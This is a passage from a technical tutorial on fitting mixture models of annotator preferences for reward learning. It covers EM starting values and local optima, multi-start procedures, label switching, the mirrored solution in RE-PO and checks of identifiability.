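Memory is often the deciding factor. EM-DPO keeps a full language model for each type, so its memory use grows in proportion to $K$ and its computing time at least as fast. Chidambaram and colleagues report about 15 minutes per DPO run on eight H100 processors. If each run trains one model, four types and five rounds take 20 runs, or about five hours, for a single start. Linear reward functions on a frozen model need far less computation, because the large model processes each answer once and the stored features can be reused for every type,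 round and restart. This also makes the bootstrap and Gibbs sampling practical. However, the types can then differ only in ways that the frozen features already represent.

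## Starting values and local optima

EM needs starting values for the rewards and shares, and it fails if all types start with the same rewards. Every refit then gives all types the rewards of a single model fitted to everybody, as happens with the identical copies in the printed EM-DPO algorithm. In the example with four annotators, two who always choose A and two who never do, both types' probabilities of choosing A go to 0.5 and stay there. The log-likelihood is −8.32, although −2.77 is attainable. Unequal starting shares don't help, because each person's responsibilities then equal the shares, so the refitted rewards are still identical.

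Chidambaram and colleagues warn that EM is sensitive to its starting values and may converge to a saddle point, which is a maximum in some directions but not in others. The fit in which all components are identical is a saddle point whenever people's repeated votes show lasting disagreement between them.

A nearly identical start can be almost as bad. Suppose two types judge one pair, each annotator votes $M$ times, and $x$ is the number of those votes that go to A. If the types' rewards differ by a small amount, one round of EM multiplies the difference by

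$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(x)}{M\bar p(1-\bar p)} = 1 + (M-1)\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(p_k)}{\bar p(1-\bar p)}.$$

The denominator on the left is the variance the vote counts would have if everybody chose A with the same probability $\bar p$. The four annotators give a factor of 3, so a starting difference of 0.001 becomes large within eight rounds. With one vote per person, the factor is 1 and the types never separate. With three votes per person and two equally common types that choose A with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, the factor is 1.32. If the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4, it is only 1.08, and a starting difference of 0.01 takes more than 50 rounds to reach its true size. If a run stopped after five rounds, or when the parameters hardly moved, the fit would make it look as if everybody agrees.

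### Three groups and two types

EM can converge to the wrong solution even when the types start far apart. Suppose 100 annotators, in groups of 40, 35 and 25, vote ten times on each of three pairs. Members of each group choose the first option nine times in ten on one pair, which is different for each group, and one time in ten on the other two. If an analyst fits two types to these votes, EM has three stable solutions, each of which isolates one group and merges the other two.

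| Group alone | Groups merged | Merged type's probabilities of the first option | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 35 and 25 | 0.10, 0.57, 0.43 | −1,474 |
| 35 | 40 and 25 | 0.59, 0.10, 0.41 | −1,496 |
| 25 | 40 and 35 | 0.53, 0.47, 0.10 | −1,581 |

A model with one type reaches −1,955, and a model with three types reaches −1,083. One can check these values by hand because the responsibilities are almost exactly 0 or 1. In the worst solution, the shares contribute 75 ln 0.75 + 25 ln 0.25 = −56. Each member of the isolated group contributes 30(0.9 ln 0.9 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = −9.75, or −244 for all 25. The merged type's votes contribute −1,281.

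This solution is stable because each annotator's current type fits their votes much better than the other type does. For a member of the group of 35, the merged type gives nearly even odds on two pairs where the person has a firm preference, but the type fitted to the group of 25 strongly predicts the opposite of their preference on two pairs. Every annotator's odds of belonging to their current type are more than 20 billion to one, so the next refit reproduces the merged type.

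Reaching the best solution would require all 35 to change types together. Halfway through, with half of the group's weight in each type, the log-likelihood is about −1,650, lower than at the start. More annotators in the same proportions would not remove this barrier, because they would multiply all the log-likelihoods by the same number and leave the responsibilities unchanged. More votes per person would make the responsibilities even more extreme.

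The starting values determine which solution EM finds. If one type starts with the true rewards of one group and the other starts indifferent, EM isolates that group and merges the other two. Starting from the true rewards of two groups does not guarantee the best solution either. Suppose the types start at the rewards of the groups of 35 and 25, with equal shares. Both types fit the votes of the group of 40 equally badly, so EM splits that group's weight evenly between them. The added weight of 20 members shifts the type that started at the rewards of the 25 further towards the group of 40 than it shifts the other type. The rest of the 40 then move to that type, and EM stops at a log-likelihood of −1,496.

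Even with the right number of types, three, EM can still assign two of them to the group of 40 and merge the other two groups in the third. The log-likelihood is again −1,474, about 390 below the maximum. An analyst who trusted this fit would conclude that 60 per cent of annotators were close to undecided on two of the pairs, when every annotator has a nine-to-one preference on all three.

### What theory says about bad optima

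The best-known results concern mixtures of Gaussians, where each data point scatters around the mean of its component. *Local Maxima in the Likelihood of Gaussian Mixture Models* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) proved that bad local maxima exist for three or more components, even with unlimited data, equal shares and well-separated means. The likelihood at these maxima can be arbitrarily lower than at the global maximum. When the starting means are chosen at random, the probability that EM converges to a bad solution approaches one exponentially fast as the number of components grows.

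Random starts get worse as the number of components grows. If there are $K$ equal groups and each type starts at a randomly chosen member, the probability that every group supplies one starting point is $K!/K^K$, which is 50 per cent for two groups, 22 per cent for three and 4 per cent for five. EM can sometimes recover from a start that misses a group, but it has to move a type across a region where the likelihood may be lower.

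The theory is much more favourable for two Gaussians. *Ten Steps of EM Suffice for Mixtures of Two Gaussians* (Daskalakis, Tzamos and Zampetakis, 2017) proves that EM converges quickly to the correct means from a random start if the components have equal shares and a known covariance. EM can have trouble when the shares are unequal. *Benefits of Over-Parameterization with EM* (Xu, Hsu and Maleki, 2018) studies two symmetric Gaussians with known shares. EM often failed when it held the shares at their true values, but it succeeded from almost every start when it estimated them as well. So it seems sensible to let the shares of a preference mixture vary during the search, even if a survey has already measured them.

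The negative results essentially carry over to choice data. When people vote many times on the same pairs, their vote fractions scatter around their type's choice probabilities much as Gaussian data scatter around a mean, and fitting can get stuck in the same way in the three-group example. The positive results are harder to transfer because they assume that the population has two components and that the noise is Gaussian. The example has three local optima with only two fitted types because its population has three groups, and Gaussian noise is a poor description of two or three binary votes per person. A proof for two Gaussians therefore doesn't justify fitting two types of annotator from a single start.

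### Random starts

A common way to choose starting values is to assign annotators to types at random and refit. With many annotators, the types then start out nearly identical, since each receives a representative sample of the population. Suppose 1,000 people each vote three times on a pair, and half of them choose A with probability 0.7 and half with probability 0.3. Two random halves of this population typically differ by about 0.02 in how often they choose A, while the true difference between the types is 0.4. After five rounds, the fitted difference would still be only about 0.08. Adding annotators makes this method worse because it shrinks the starting difference.

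It is better to draw one or a few annotators for each type and fit its starting values to their votes alone. Such a small sample needs strong regularisation, but the types' starting values are then far apart.

Another option is to scatter the types around the *pooled estimate*, the single reward function that best fits everybody's votes. This keeps the starting values in a plausible region, but the centre of that region is biased. In *The Sign Estimator*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025) proved that for linear rewards and normally distributed feature differences, the pooled estimate points in the direction of a weighted average of people's weight vectors. Each person is weighted by the average variance of their choices, so people with firm preferences, whose choices vary little, have little influence. If the features are independent with unit variance, a person whose weight vector has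 length 1 counts nearly three times as much as a person whose vector has length 5.

Small perturbations of the pooled estimate may all lie near the types with weak preferences and far from a type with strong ones. If two opposite types have equal shares, the pooled estimate is zero, and small perturbations of it give nearly identical starting values. Random starting values should be spread at least as widely as the expected differences in reward between types, and they should vary in length as well as direction.

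Aouad and colleagues avoid fitting a mixture, which they call notoriously difficult and often unidentifiable. Their method estimates only the direction of the average weight vector and assumes that preferences are symmetric around that average. This removes the problem of choosing starting values for a mixture when someone needs only one reward function, but it doesn't show what a minority prefers.

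### Clustering annotators first

K-means is the natural way to get starting values from the data. It represents each annotator as a point, assigns each point to the nearest of $K$ centres, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats. But k-means also has local optima. If each annotator in the three-group example is represented by their three vote fractions, k-means has the same three stopping points as EM. A single run can therefore start EM at the worst of them, and EM will stay there. Repeating k-means hundreds of times takes almost no time, and the k-means objective ranks the three solutions in the same order as the likelihood.

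The choice of points to cluster matters more than the clustering algorithm. Chidambaram and colleagues compared EM-DPO with a baseline that clusters annotators by the texts they preferred. When annotators see different questions, the average of an annotator's preferred texts depends partly on the topics they saw, so the clusters may group annotators by topic instead of taste. Subtracting the features of the rejected answer from those of the chosen one removes whatever the two answers share.

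For linear rewards this difference has a useful interpretation. Near zero, the logistic curve is almost straight, so the average of the chosen-minus-rejected differences is approximately

$$\tfrac12\, E[d\,d^\top]\,\beta,$$

where $d$ is the feature difference between the two options and $\beta$ is the annotator's weight vector. If the features are independent and have equal variance, each annotator's average points along that person's own weights.

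The average is noisy when there are many features. With 1,000 features of unit variance and 32 votes per person, the noise has length about 5.6, while the part that reflects taste is half as long as $\beta$. Distances between people are then mostly noise, so reducing the number of features before clustering makes the clustering more reliable.

Chidambaram and colleagues also suggest taking starting values from annotators' demographics or from the initial guesses of a language model acting as a judge. Neither source has to assign every annotator to the correct type, since EM can correct individual assignments. But starting from demographics steers the search towards types that follow demographic lines. If other starting values reach a higher likelihood, the demographic division is not the best description of the votes.

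### Moments and spectral methods

A moment estimate is a set of parameter values for which the model reproduces selected frequencies in the data. For two types and three pairs, the formulas given earlier give such an estimate without iteration or starting values.

With a finite sample, the formulas can give impossible answers, which are informative. For two types, the product of the three covariances cannot be negative. In the three-group example, someone who favours the first option on one pair tends to reject it on the others, so all three covariances are negative, as is their product. No mixture of two types could produce these votes, whatever starting values were used to fit it.

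Zhao and colleagues developed a moment method for two Plackett–Luce types and four items. It matches 20 frequencies: how often each item comes first (4), how often each ordered pair takes the top two places (12), and how often four particular complete rankings occur (4). Suppose 8 people in 20 rank item 1 first. If $\theta_1$ and $\theta_1'$ are the item's weights in the two types, after scaling each type's weights to add up to one, then the method tries to satisfy

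$$\alpha\theta_1 + (1-\alpha)\theta_1' = 0.4,$$

along with 19 similar equations. It minimises the sum of the squared errors. The equations are enough to identify the mixture, so the estimate converges to the truth as the number of rankings grows, as long as the parameters stay away from zero.

The method is fast because it goes through the rankings only once, to count the frequencies. The time the minimisation then takes does not depend on the number of rankings, while every round of EM has to process all of them. In simulations with up to 2,000 rankings, Zhao and colleagues found the moment method much faster than an EM algorithm from 2008, and above 1,000 rankings it was also more accurate.

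The accuracy comparison is weak because Zhao and colleagues stopped EM after 10 or 20 rounds without checking for convergence. EM's error did not fall as the number of rankings increased, whereas the error of a true maximum likelihood estimate would have. The experiment therefore shows that the moment method is more accurate than an unfinished EM run, but not whether it is more accurate than EM run to convergence. Zhao and colleagues suggest starting EM from the moment estimate, which combines the speed of the moment method with the statistical efficiency of EM. The moment method's squared-error objective may also have local optima, so it is worth minimizing from more than one starting point.

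*Spectral* starts extend the same idea to more types. If $K$ types answer the same pairs, their average responses differ in at most $K-1$ independent directions, however many pairs there are. The leading directions of the covariance between a person's answers estimate this space. Projecting each annotator's answers onto it discards most of the noise, and k-means can then group the projected points. *Efficient and Accurate Learning of Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models* proposes a starting estimate for rankings, with a proof of its accuracy, because random starts may be poor and require many restarts. Such proofs assume that the model is correct, so if the population has more types than the fitted model, a spectral start is just another reasonable guess.

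### Annealing and leaky assignment

*Annealing* changes the search as well as the start. It computes the responsibilities from a flattened likelihood,

$$\gamma_{ik} \propto \big(\alpha_k F_k(i)\big)^{b},$$

with an exponent $b$ that begins near zero and rises gradually to 1. While $b$ is small, the votes have little influence on the assignment and all types stay together at the pooled estimate. The growth factor for small differences is now $b$ times what it was before, so the types separate only when $b$ is large enough to bring the factor above 1. For the four annotators this happens at $b = 1/3$.

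In the three-group example, two types begin to separate at about $b = 0.1$. The first split to grow puts the groups of 40 and 35 on opposite sides, with the group of 25 leaning towards the group of 35. This split leads towards the best of the three solutions. Annealing does not guarantee this, because the first split under a flattened likelihood may not be part of the best solution at $b = 1$. Annealing also needs a small random disturbance at each step, or the types will remain identical.

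A related method protects types with few users. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*, learn rewards for simulated robots from users who label trajectories good or bad. Their algorithm assigns each user to the most probable type, which can leave a type with very few users during the search. Refitting that type then overfits those users' labels and destabilises the next assignment. To prevent this, they also fit each type to all the other users' labels with a small weight $\nu$. If a type loses all its users, its next refit weights everyone equally and moves it to the pooled estimate, from which it can recover.

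The leak biases estimates towards the pooled estimate, most strongly for the smallest types. With 100 users and $\nu = 0.05$, the outsiders' combined weight is 4.75 for a type with five members, almost as much as the members' own, but only 2.5 for a type with 50 members. Kim and colleagues prove that each round improves a well-defined objective when the shares are fixed, but this does not rule out a poor local optimum. An analyst who cares about minorities could use the leak early and remove it for the final rounds.

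### When the highest likelihood is the wrong answer

All these methods assume that a higher likelihood means a better fit. *A Jury, Not an Electorate* (Rozza, Mambelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a case where that assumption fails badly. Its data are nine language models' answers to 1,560 factual test questions, not human preferences, but the optimisation problem is similar enough to be instructive. The hidden variable is the correct answer to each question, and EM estimates each model's reliability from how the models' answers agree.

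They ran EM from 25 starts on each of ten random splits of the questions. The table counts the runs that reached the same solution as the default start, which sets every reliability to 0.6.

| Starting reliabilities | Eight sampled answers per model | One answer per model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 for every model | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 0.3 for every model | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| 0.5, 0.9, or agreement with the most common answer | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
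| Random | 197 of 200 | 144 of 200 |
| Total | 247 of 250 | 184 of 250 |

With eight answers per model, multi-start works as intended. The three runs that ended elsewhere had log-likelihoods about 9,600 lower, so choosing the highest likelihood discards them. With one answer per model, the 66 other runs found a solution whose log-likelihood was 33 to 114 higher than that of the default solution, so choosing the highest likelihood would select it on every split. In this solution, the strongest models are estimated to be unreliable, and only about 9 per cent of the questions are answered correctly, compared with 71 to 75 per cent for the default.

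The search found a better maximum, but more starts cannot fix a likelihood that does not describe the data well enough. The likelihood assumes that errors are independent once the correct answer is known, but when two of these language models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer over 10 percentage points more often than independence would imply. Similarly, annotators' votes may share influences that a mixture omits, such as answer order or fatigue.

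Rozza and colleagues also tried giving a model's eight answers the weight of a single answer, which amounts to setting the annealing exponent $b$ to 1/8. With groups of only three models, 58 of 84 fits then collapsed to an average accuracy of 16 per cent, while none collapsed when the answers had their full weight. An annealed search should therefore always finish at $b = 1$, and the analyst should compare likelihoods only there.

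Comparing each fit's verdicts with the most common answers detected most of the collapsed fits without using any correct answers. On one split, the collapsed fits agreed with the most common answer on 17 per cent of questions on average, against 67 per cent for the other fits. A threshold of 40 per cent flagged 54 of the 58 collapsed fits and 2 of the 26 others. Preference mixtures need a different outside check, because a minority's rewards ought to differ from the majority's. A developer could interview a few annotators about their tastes and check whether the fit places them in sensible types.

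### A multi-start procedure

Zhu, Fang and Zheng (2026), in *TRAIL-IRL*, describe a complete procedure for the related problem of grouping trajectories, including the migration tracks of white storks, by the reward each traveller seems to pursue and how consistently it does so. They first fit a single reference reward to all trajectories. They then generate starting values by moving the rewards away from the reference in different directions and varying the level of randomness, while giving every group an equal share. They run EM from each start, optionally after short trial runs to eliminate the weakest starts, and keep the fit with the highest training likelihood.

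Even so, Zhu and colleagues report medians instead of means when they compare models in simulation, to limit the influence of fits that may have stopped at poor local optima. Running many starts lowers the risk of ending at a poor optimum but does not eliminate it.

The procedure below adapts theirs to preference data and adds safeguards against the failures described above.

1. **Fit one reward function to everybody.** Record its log-likelihood. A mixture can always match this value by giving all types the same rewards, so a run that ends there has probably failed to separate the types.
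2. **Prepare 20 to 50 starts of several kinds.** Include types fitted to a few random annotators each, wide draws around the pooled estimate, the best of many k-means runs on chosen-minus-rejected features, and a moment or spectral estimate if the design allows one. Use equal shares at first and let EM update them.
3. **Check that each start separates people.** Compute the responsibilities before the first refit. If they are all close to $1/K$, widen the differences between the types.
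4. **Run about ten rounds from every start.** Continue with the best third, plus the best start of each kind. A slow run may overtake a fast one later, so don't keep only the leader.
5. **Run the survivors to convergence.** Use the same data, penalty and likelihood for all of them, with $b = 1$ and no leak. Test convergence by continuing for several dozen more rounds or by switching to a method that uses curvature.
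6. **Save every result, not just the winner.** Record the log-likelihood, the shares and the predicted choices on a fixed set of pairs, since the numbering of the types may differ between runs.
7. **Rank the runs by likelihood, then inspect the leaders.** Look for tiny types, extreme rewards and known annotators in implausible places. If the top solution fails these checks, reconsider the model before accepting the runner-up.
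8. **Count how many starts reached the top solution.** If only one did, run more. When a fifth of starts lead to the best solution, 20 independent starts all miss it about 1 per cent of the time. When one in twenty does, it takes about 60 starts to have a 95 per cent chance of finding it.

Repeating the whole fit takes a lot of compute for large language models. One EM-DPO start with four types takes roughly five hours on eight H100 processors, so 20 starts would take about 100 hours. It takes less compute to search using linear rewards on the frozen features of one model, then use the resulting responsibilities to start a single run of the full method. This search can miss types that differ only in ways those features do not represent, so if there is enough compute for a second full run, it should start from a different solution.

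## Label switching and mirrored solutions

Renumbering the types does not change the predictions of a single maximum-likelihood fit, but inconsistent numbering can cause errors when someone combines several fits. Suppose that two types of equal size give a feature the weights +2 and −2, and that 100 runs from random starts all recover them exactly. Type 1 has weight +2 in about half the runs and −2 in the others, and type 2 has the opposite weight in each run, so both types' average weights are about zero. These averages describe people who are indifferent to the feature, although every run recovered two types with opposite preferences.

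Label switching also distorts measures of spread. Type 1's weight has a standard deviation of 2 across these runs, although the runs differ only in their labels. In a bootstrap, an analyst would report that number as the standard error. With the same switching, shares of 70 and 30 per cent would both average 50.

Successive checkpoints of one run normally keep the same component numbering because each update starts from the last one, but checkpoints from different runs generally do not. Starting every bootstrap refit from the original estimates also usually preserves the numbering, but the refits tend to stay near the original optimum and miss any competing one.

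### Sorting the types

The simplest remedy is an ordering constraint, such as always calling the largest type number 1. In theory this works whenever the types differ in the quantity used to order them, but in a finite sample it works only if they differ by much more than the sampling error. Zhao and colleagues use ordering to set label switching aside before they ask whether a mixture is identifiable.

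Suppose that 104 of 200 annotators belong to the type with weight +2 and 96 to the type with weight −2. In more than a quarter of bootstrap samples, the second type will have more members than the first. If the analyst sorts the types by share in each sample and then averages the weights across samples, the larger type's weight comes out at about 0.9 instead of 2. Sorting by weight would solve the problem here, but it would fail for types that have the same weight on this feature and different weights on another.

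In a well-known example from astronomy, Jasra, Holmes and Stephens (2005) used posterior samples to fit six normal distributions to the velocities of 82 galaxies (*Markov Chain Monte Carlo Methods and the Label Switching Problem*). They estimated the six means twice, once after sorting the means within each draw and once with a relabelling algorithm described below.

| Estimated mean (thousand km/s) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
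|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After sorting | 8.07 | 16.46 | 19.90 | 22.21 | 25.62 | 34.84 |
| After relabelling | 9.71 | 19.01 | 19.88 | 22.71 | 22.86 | 32.92 |

Both rows add up to 127.1 because both methods only rearrange the same draws. The relabelled estimates give components 4 and 5 almost the same mean. Sorting moves them 3.4 apart because it labels whichever has the lower mean in each draw as component 4.

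In *label.switching*, a guide to software for this problem, Papastamoulis (2015) writes that a constraint rarely separates the different numberings of the components. Jasra and colleagues consider it almost impossible to find a suitable constraint when each component has many parameters, as a reward function usually does.

### Posterior draws

In Bayesian sampling, label switching follows from the model itself. If the prior treats all types alike, renumbering them changes neither the prior nor the likelihood, so the posterior has $K!$ identical copies of every solution. Every type then has the same marginal posterior distribution, and therefore the same posterior mean. In the example with weights +2 and −2, the exact posterior mean is zero for both types, so a longer run would estimate zero more precisely without recovering either weight. Stephens (2000), in *Dealing with label switching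 in mixture models*, says that such averages often give "nonsensical answers".

*Learning Multimodal Rewards from Rankings* uses a symmetric prior and mentions the posterior expectation as one way to estimate the rewards and shares. With that prior, averaging over samples from the whole posterior would give every type the same rewards. The paper's experiments avoid this problem by using a maximum likelihood estimate to measure errors in the rewards. They do average the predicted probability of a ranking over the posterior, but that probability does not depend on how the types are numbered.

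A sampler that never switches labels gives sensible-looking averages only because it has missed most of the posterior. Jasra and colleagues simulated 100 data points from four well-separated normal distributions and ran a Gibbs sampler for 150,000 iterations. It found the four means but stayed in one of the 24 possible numberings of the components throughout. They then used tempering, which temporarily flattens the posterior so that the sampler can cross between its peaks. This sampler reached 22 of the 24 numberings.

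Statisticians disagree about how much this matters. Jasra and colleagues say a sampler must at least visit all the numberings before it can be considered converged. Others argue that the extra copies contain no new information, and that anyone who wants them can add a step that renumbers the types at random. But that step hides a warning sign, because a sampler that cannot cross between two numberings may also be unable to cross between different solutions, such as the three ways of merging groups in the earlier example with 100 annotators. Random renumbering makes such a sampler switch perfectly between numberings without helping it find the other solutions.

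Running many chains from different starting points is a better check. In a demonstration with two types and one feature, *Learning Multimodal Rewards from Rankings* compared one chain of 2,000 steps with 100 chains of 20 steps, and the short chains covered the regions of the posterior far more evenly. But different starting points can produce an even spread without any chain crossing between regions. This is harmless when the regions are copies of one solution, because the copies have equal probability. When the regions are different solutions, the number of chains in each may reflect the starting points more than the posterior.

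### Relabelling after sampling

Relabelling algorithms let the sampler switch and renumber the draws afterwards. Stephens's method makes the draws agree as closely as possible about who belongs to which type. Let $p_{ik}^{(t)}$ be annotator $i$'s responsibility for type $k$ in draw $t$. The algorithm, as Papastamoulis sets it out, runs as follows:

1. Average the responsibilities over all draws, using the current numbering of each. Call the averages $q_{ik}$.
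2. For each draw, choose the renumbering $\tau$ that minimises
$$\sum_i \sum_k p_{i\tau(k)}^{(t)} \log \frac{p_{i\tau(k)}^{(t)}}{q_{ik}}.$$
3. Repeat until the total over all draws stops falling.

The sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. The procedure resembles k-means and can also stop at a local optimum, so Jasra and colleagues advise several starts. For example, if the draws begin in thoroughly mixed numberings, all the averages are close to $1/K$, and step 2 has little basis for choosing between numberings.

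The algorithm's main drawback is the storage it needs. With 10,000 draws, 5,000 annotators and four types, it needs 200 million probabilities, which take up 1.6 gigabytes in double precision. Quantargo's *Checking for Label Switching in the Mallows Mixture Model* documents a package for mixtures of another ranking model. The package writes the probabilities to a file at every iteration because they may take up too much memory.

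A less demanding method picks one draw with high posterior probability as a reference, or pivot, and renumbers the types in every other draw so that as many annotators as possible have the same type as in the pivot. It needs only each annotator's sampled type, a quarter as many numbers in this case. A related method instead compares each draw's parameters with the pivot's. Jasra and colleagues object that this method can fail when the posterior contains several different solutions, because the pivot represents only one of them.

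### Matching types between runs

With a handful of fits, one can match the types in two runs by computing the distance between every type in one run and every type in the other, then choosing the pairing with the smallest total distance. The result depends on how distance is measured. Comparing network weights works poorly because very different weights can compute the same function. Raw rewards contain the arbitrary constant, which one can remove by subtracting each type's average reward for the prompt.

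Choice probabilities remove it and keep extreme rewards from dominating the distance. Reward differences of 6 and 10, for example, correspond to nearly equal probabilities of 0.998 and 0.99995. A good distance is therefore the average absolute difference between two types' predicted choice probabilities on a fixed set of pairs. The set should include pairs on which the types disagree, since all types have similar choice probabilities when the two answers are nearly equal.

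Suppose these are the distances between two runs with three types each, in percentage points:

| | Run B, type 1 | Run B, type 2 | Run B, type 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run A, type 1 | 5 | 8 | 28 |
| Run A, type 2 | 7 | 20 | 32 |
| Run A, type 3 | 25 | 32 | 4 |

Taking the closest pair first matches A3 with B3 and then A1 with B1. This leaves A2 with B2, at a distance of 20, for a total of 29. Matching A1 with B2, A2 with B1 and A3 with B3 gives 8 + 7 + 4 = 19, the smallest of the six possible totals. With ten types there are 3.6 million possible matchings, but the Hungarian algorithm finds the best one without trying them all. *Learning Multimodal Rewards from Rankings* uses it to pair learned reward weights with the true ones before computing errors.

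With more than two runs, the safest approach is to match each run's types to those of the run with the highest likelihood, then average the predicted probabilities of the matched types. Averaging the network weights would be wrong even after matching, because matched types can have unrelated weights.

A best matching always exists, even between runs that found different solutions. In the earlier example with groups of 40, 35 and 25 annotators, one solution with two types isolates the group of 40 and another isolates the group of 35. The best matching pairs the isolated group in each solution with the merged groups in the other, at distances of 21 and 22 points. Averaging these pairs would blend two incompatible descriptions of the population. An analyst should therefore check the distance between each matched pair before averaging, and compare the likelihoods of the runs if any distance is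 large.

### Quantities that need no numbering

*Relabelling in Bayesian mixture models by pivotal units* (2015) points out that relabelling is unnecessary when the quantities of interest do not depend on the labels. Predicted vote shares are one example, and the prediction for a known annotator's next vote is another. The probability that two annotators share a type is especially useful for comparing fits. For annotators $i$ and $j$ it is

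$$s_{ij} = \sum_k \gamma_{ik}\gamma_{jk}.$$

If annotators $i$ and $j$ have responsibilities (0.9, 0.1) and (0.8, 0.2), the probability $s_{ij}$ that they share a type is 0.72 + 0.02 = 0.74, and exchanging the types gives the same sum. One can therefore average $s_{ij}$ over runs or posterior draws without matching types between them, provided $s_{ij}$ is computed within each run or draw first. Averaging the responsibilities first gives every annotator one half for each type when the numbering is random, and every pair then appears to share a type with probability one half.

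These probabilities show which annotators are likely to share a type, but not what they prefer. To describe a group's preferences, an analyst can select annotators who nearly always share a type and average the predictions for them.

### The mirrored solution

Some models estimate how reliable each annotator is along with the rewards, and they have a more dangerous symmetry. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, a method for training language models on noisy votes, assume a single underlying preference for everybody. Annotator $a$ reports it correctly with probability $\eta_a$ and reverses it otherwise. If $\Delta$ is the reward difference between A and B, the probability of a vote for A is

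$$P = \eta_a\,\sigma(\Delta) + (1-\eta_a)\,\sigma(-\Delta).$$

Now reverse the reward function, which turns $\Delta$ into $-\Delta$, and replace every annotator's $\eta_a$ by $1-\eta_a$. The formula becomes

$$(1-\eta_a)\,\sigma(-\Delta) + \eta_a\,\sigma(\Delta),$$

which has the same two terms in the other order. With $\eta_a = 0.9$ and $\sigma(\Delta) = 0.8$, both versions give 0.72 + 0.02 = 0.74. The two solutions have the same likelihood for any dataset, however many votes each person casts.

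Rearranging the formula shows what the votes can determine:

$$P - \tfrac12 = (2\eta_a - 1)\big(\sigma(\Delta) - \tfrac12\big).$$

Reversing the solution changes the sign of both factors and leaves their product unchanged. The sizes of the factors can also be ambiguous, since a perfectly reliable annotator with $\sigma(\Delta) = 0.74$ also gives a vote share of 0.74. Comparisons that connect many answers can determine the sizes through the logistic curve, but not the signs, because negating every score in a Bradley–Terry model gives another Bradley–Terry model.

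Mathematically, the reversal swaps two classes of vote, correct and incorrect. Renumbering a mixture leaves the same types with the same preferences, but this swap changes what the language model learns, because RE-PO trains it to agree with the votes classified as correct. In the mirrored solution, the model would learn to produce the answers that reliable annotators rejected.

The usual way to choose between the mirrored solutions is to assume that reliability exceeds one half, at least on average. Cao and colleagues start every reliability between 0.5 and 1, but their updates don't keep it in that range. The starting value still matters because it sets the direction and size of the first training step. If the model initially gives both answers a probability of one half, a vote pushes the reward difference toward the chosen answer with strength $\eta_a - \tfrac12$, where $\eta_a$ is the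 starting reliability. The strength is 0.4 for a starting reliability of 0.9 and 0.05 for 0.55. If the starting reliability is below one half, the push reverses and training moves toward the mirrored solution.

In tests with Mistral 7B, starting reliabilities of 0.55, 0.75, 0.9 and 0.99 all gave higher length-controlled win rates on the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark (30.9 to 35.5 per cent) than ordinary DPO (28.5). All of these starts were above one half, so the tests do not show what happens below it, where the mirrored solution is a danger. The convergence theorem does not cover this danger either. Under the theorem, the estimated reliabilities approach the true ones from any start between 0 and 1, but only with the preference model fixed at the truth. This rules out the mirrored solution, in which that model is reversed.

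The assumption causes a problem when people have different tastes. An annotator with opposite tastes and a reliability of 0.9 casts the same votes as one with the majority's tastes and a reliability of 0.1. RE-PO has only one reward function, so it would treat a consistent dissenter as someone who is usually mistaken and count most of that person's votes in reverse. On MultiPref, a dataset with 227 annotators, it estimated much lower reliability for a tail of annotators than for the rest. It also raised the win rate for Llama 3 8B from 36.7 to 41.1 per cent, but the judge was a language model, so the gain doesn't show whether those annotators were careless or wanted something else.

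An **informed start** can also direct the search towards the intended solution. Cao and colleagues start with language models that already follow instructions well, and warn that a badly misaligned one could lead the method to trust incorrect votes. With DPO, a good starting model may not help at first, because it usually also serves as the reference model. Every implied reward difference then starts at zero, and the starting reliabilities alone determine the direction of the search. Any start only selects one of two solutions with equal likelihood, so a fit that reaches the wrong one can't be detected from its likelihood.

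**Trusted labels** make the likelihoods of the two mirrored solutions differ. Suppose a developer has ten comparisons from people whose reliability is assumed to be 1, and each solution gives its preferred answer a probability of 0.8. If eight of the ten votes agree with one solution and two with its mirror image, the odds in favour of the first are $4^{6}$, or about 4,100 to one. So few labels are enough because they only have to determine a sign. When annotators disagree about what a good answer is, choosing whom to trust also decides whose preferences count as correct.

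## Diagnosing a fit and choosing the number of types

Relabelling removes only the harmless differences between runs. The remaining differences may come from a search that stopped short of the best fit, from data that cannot distinguish between two descriptions of the population, or from a wrong number of types. The five checks below help tell these causes apart, and the first two need only the results of a multi-start fit.

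### Compare the runs

**Step 1: sort the final log-likelihoods of all starts.**

| Pattern | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| Many varied starts share the highest value | The search has probably found the maximum |
| Several values, each reached by several starts | Local optima, as in the three-group example |
| A single start at the top | Too few starts |
| Most starts end at the value for one type | The types never separated |
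| Every value slightly different | Unfinished runs, or noise from random batches |

With a neural network, it helps to repeat one start with different batch orders. Differences between starts are uninformative if they are no larger than the differences between these repeats. Twenty runs from the same k-means clustering count as one start, so their agreement is weak evidence.

**The second step is to match the types across the best runs and compare their parameters and predictions.** If the likelihoods differ by much more than the noise, the run with the lower likelihood is a local optimum. If the likelihoods are equal and matched types predict the same choices, any difference in the parameters is harmless. If the likelihoods are equal but matched types predict different choices, the data probably do not identify the mixture. A likelihood gap of one or two points is also too small to choose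 between such runs.

The analyst can then compare the runs' predictions for feedback not yet collected, such as a second vote on the same pair. The best questions to ask next are those for which the predictions differ most.

### Count what the data determine

**The third step is to compute the rank of the matrix of derivatives.** The matrix has a row for each response probability that the design can reveal and a column for each parameter that remains free after the arbitrary constants are fixed. Each entry is the derivative of the row's probability with respect to the column's parameter. If the rank is lower than the number of columns, some small change in the parameters has no first-order effect on any of these probabilities.

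In the equations of Zhang and colleagues, two types over four items give six vote shares but seven unknowns, so the matrix cannot have full column rank, whatever the rewards are.

The matrix also shows which combination of parameters is undetermined. In Zhao and colleagues' car example, the cars differ by 0.4 in price and 0.3 in fuel economy, and the customers have incomes of 0.5 and 1. The two rows of derivatives are (−0.20, −0.15) and (−0.40, −0.30). The second is twice the first, so adding 3 to the price weight and subtracting 4 from the fuel weight changes neither prediction. A third car that differed from these two in a different ratio of price to fuel economy would remove the ambiguity.

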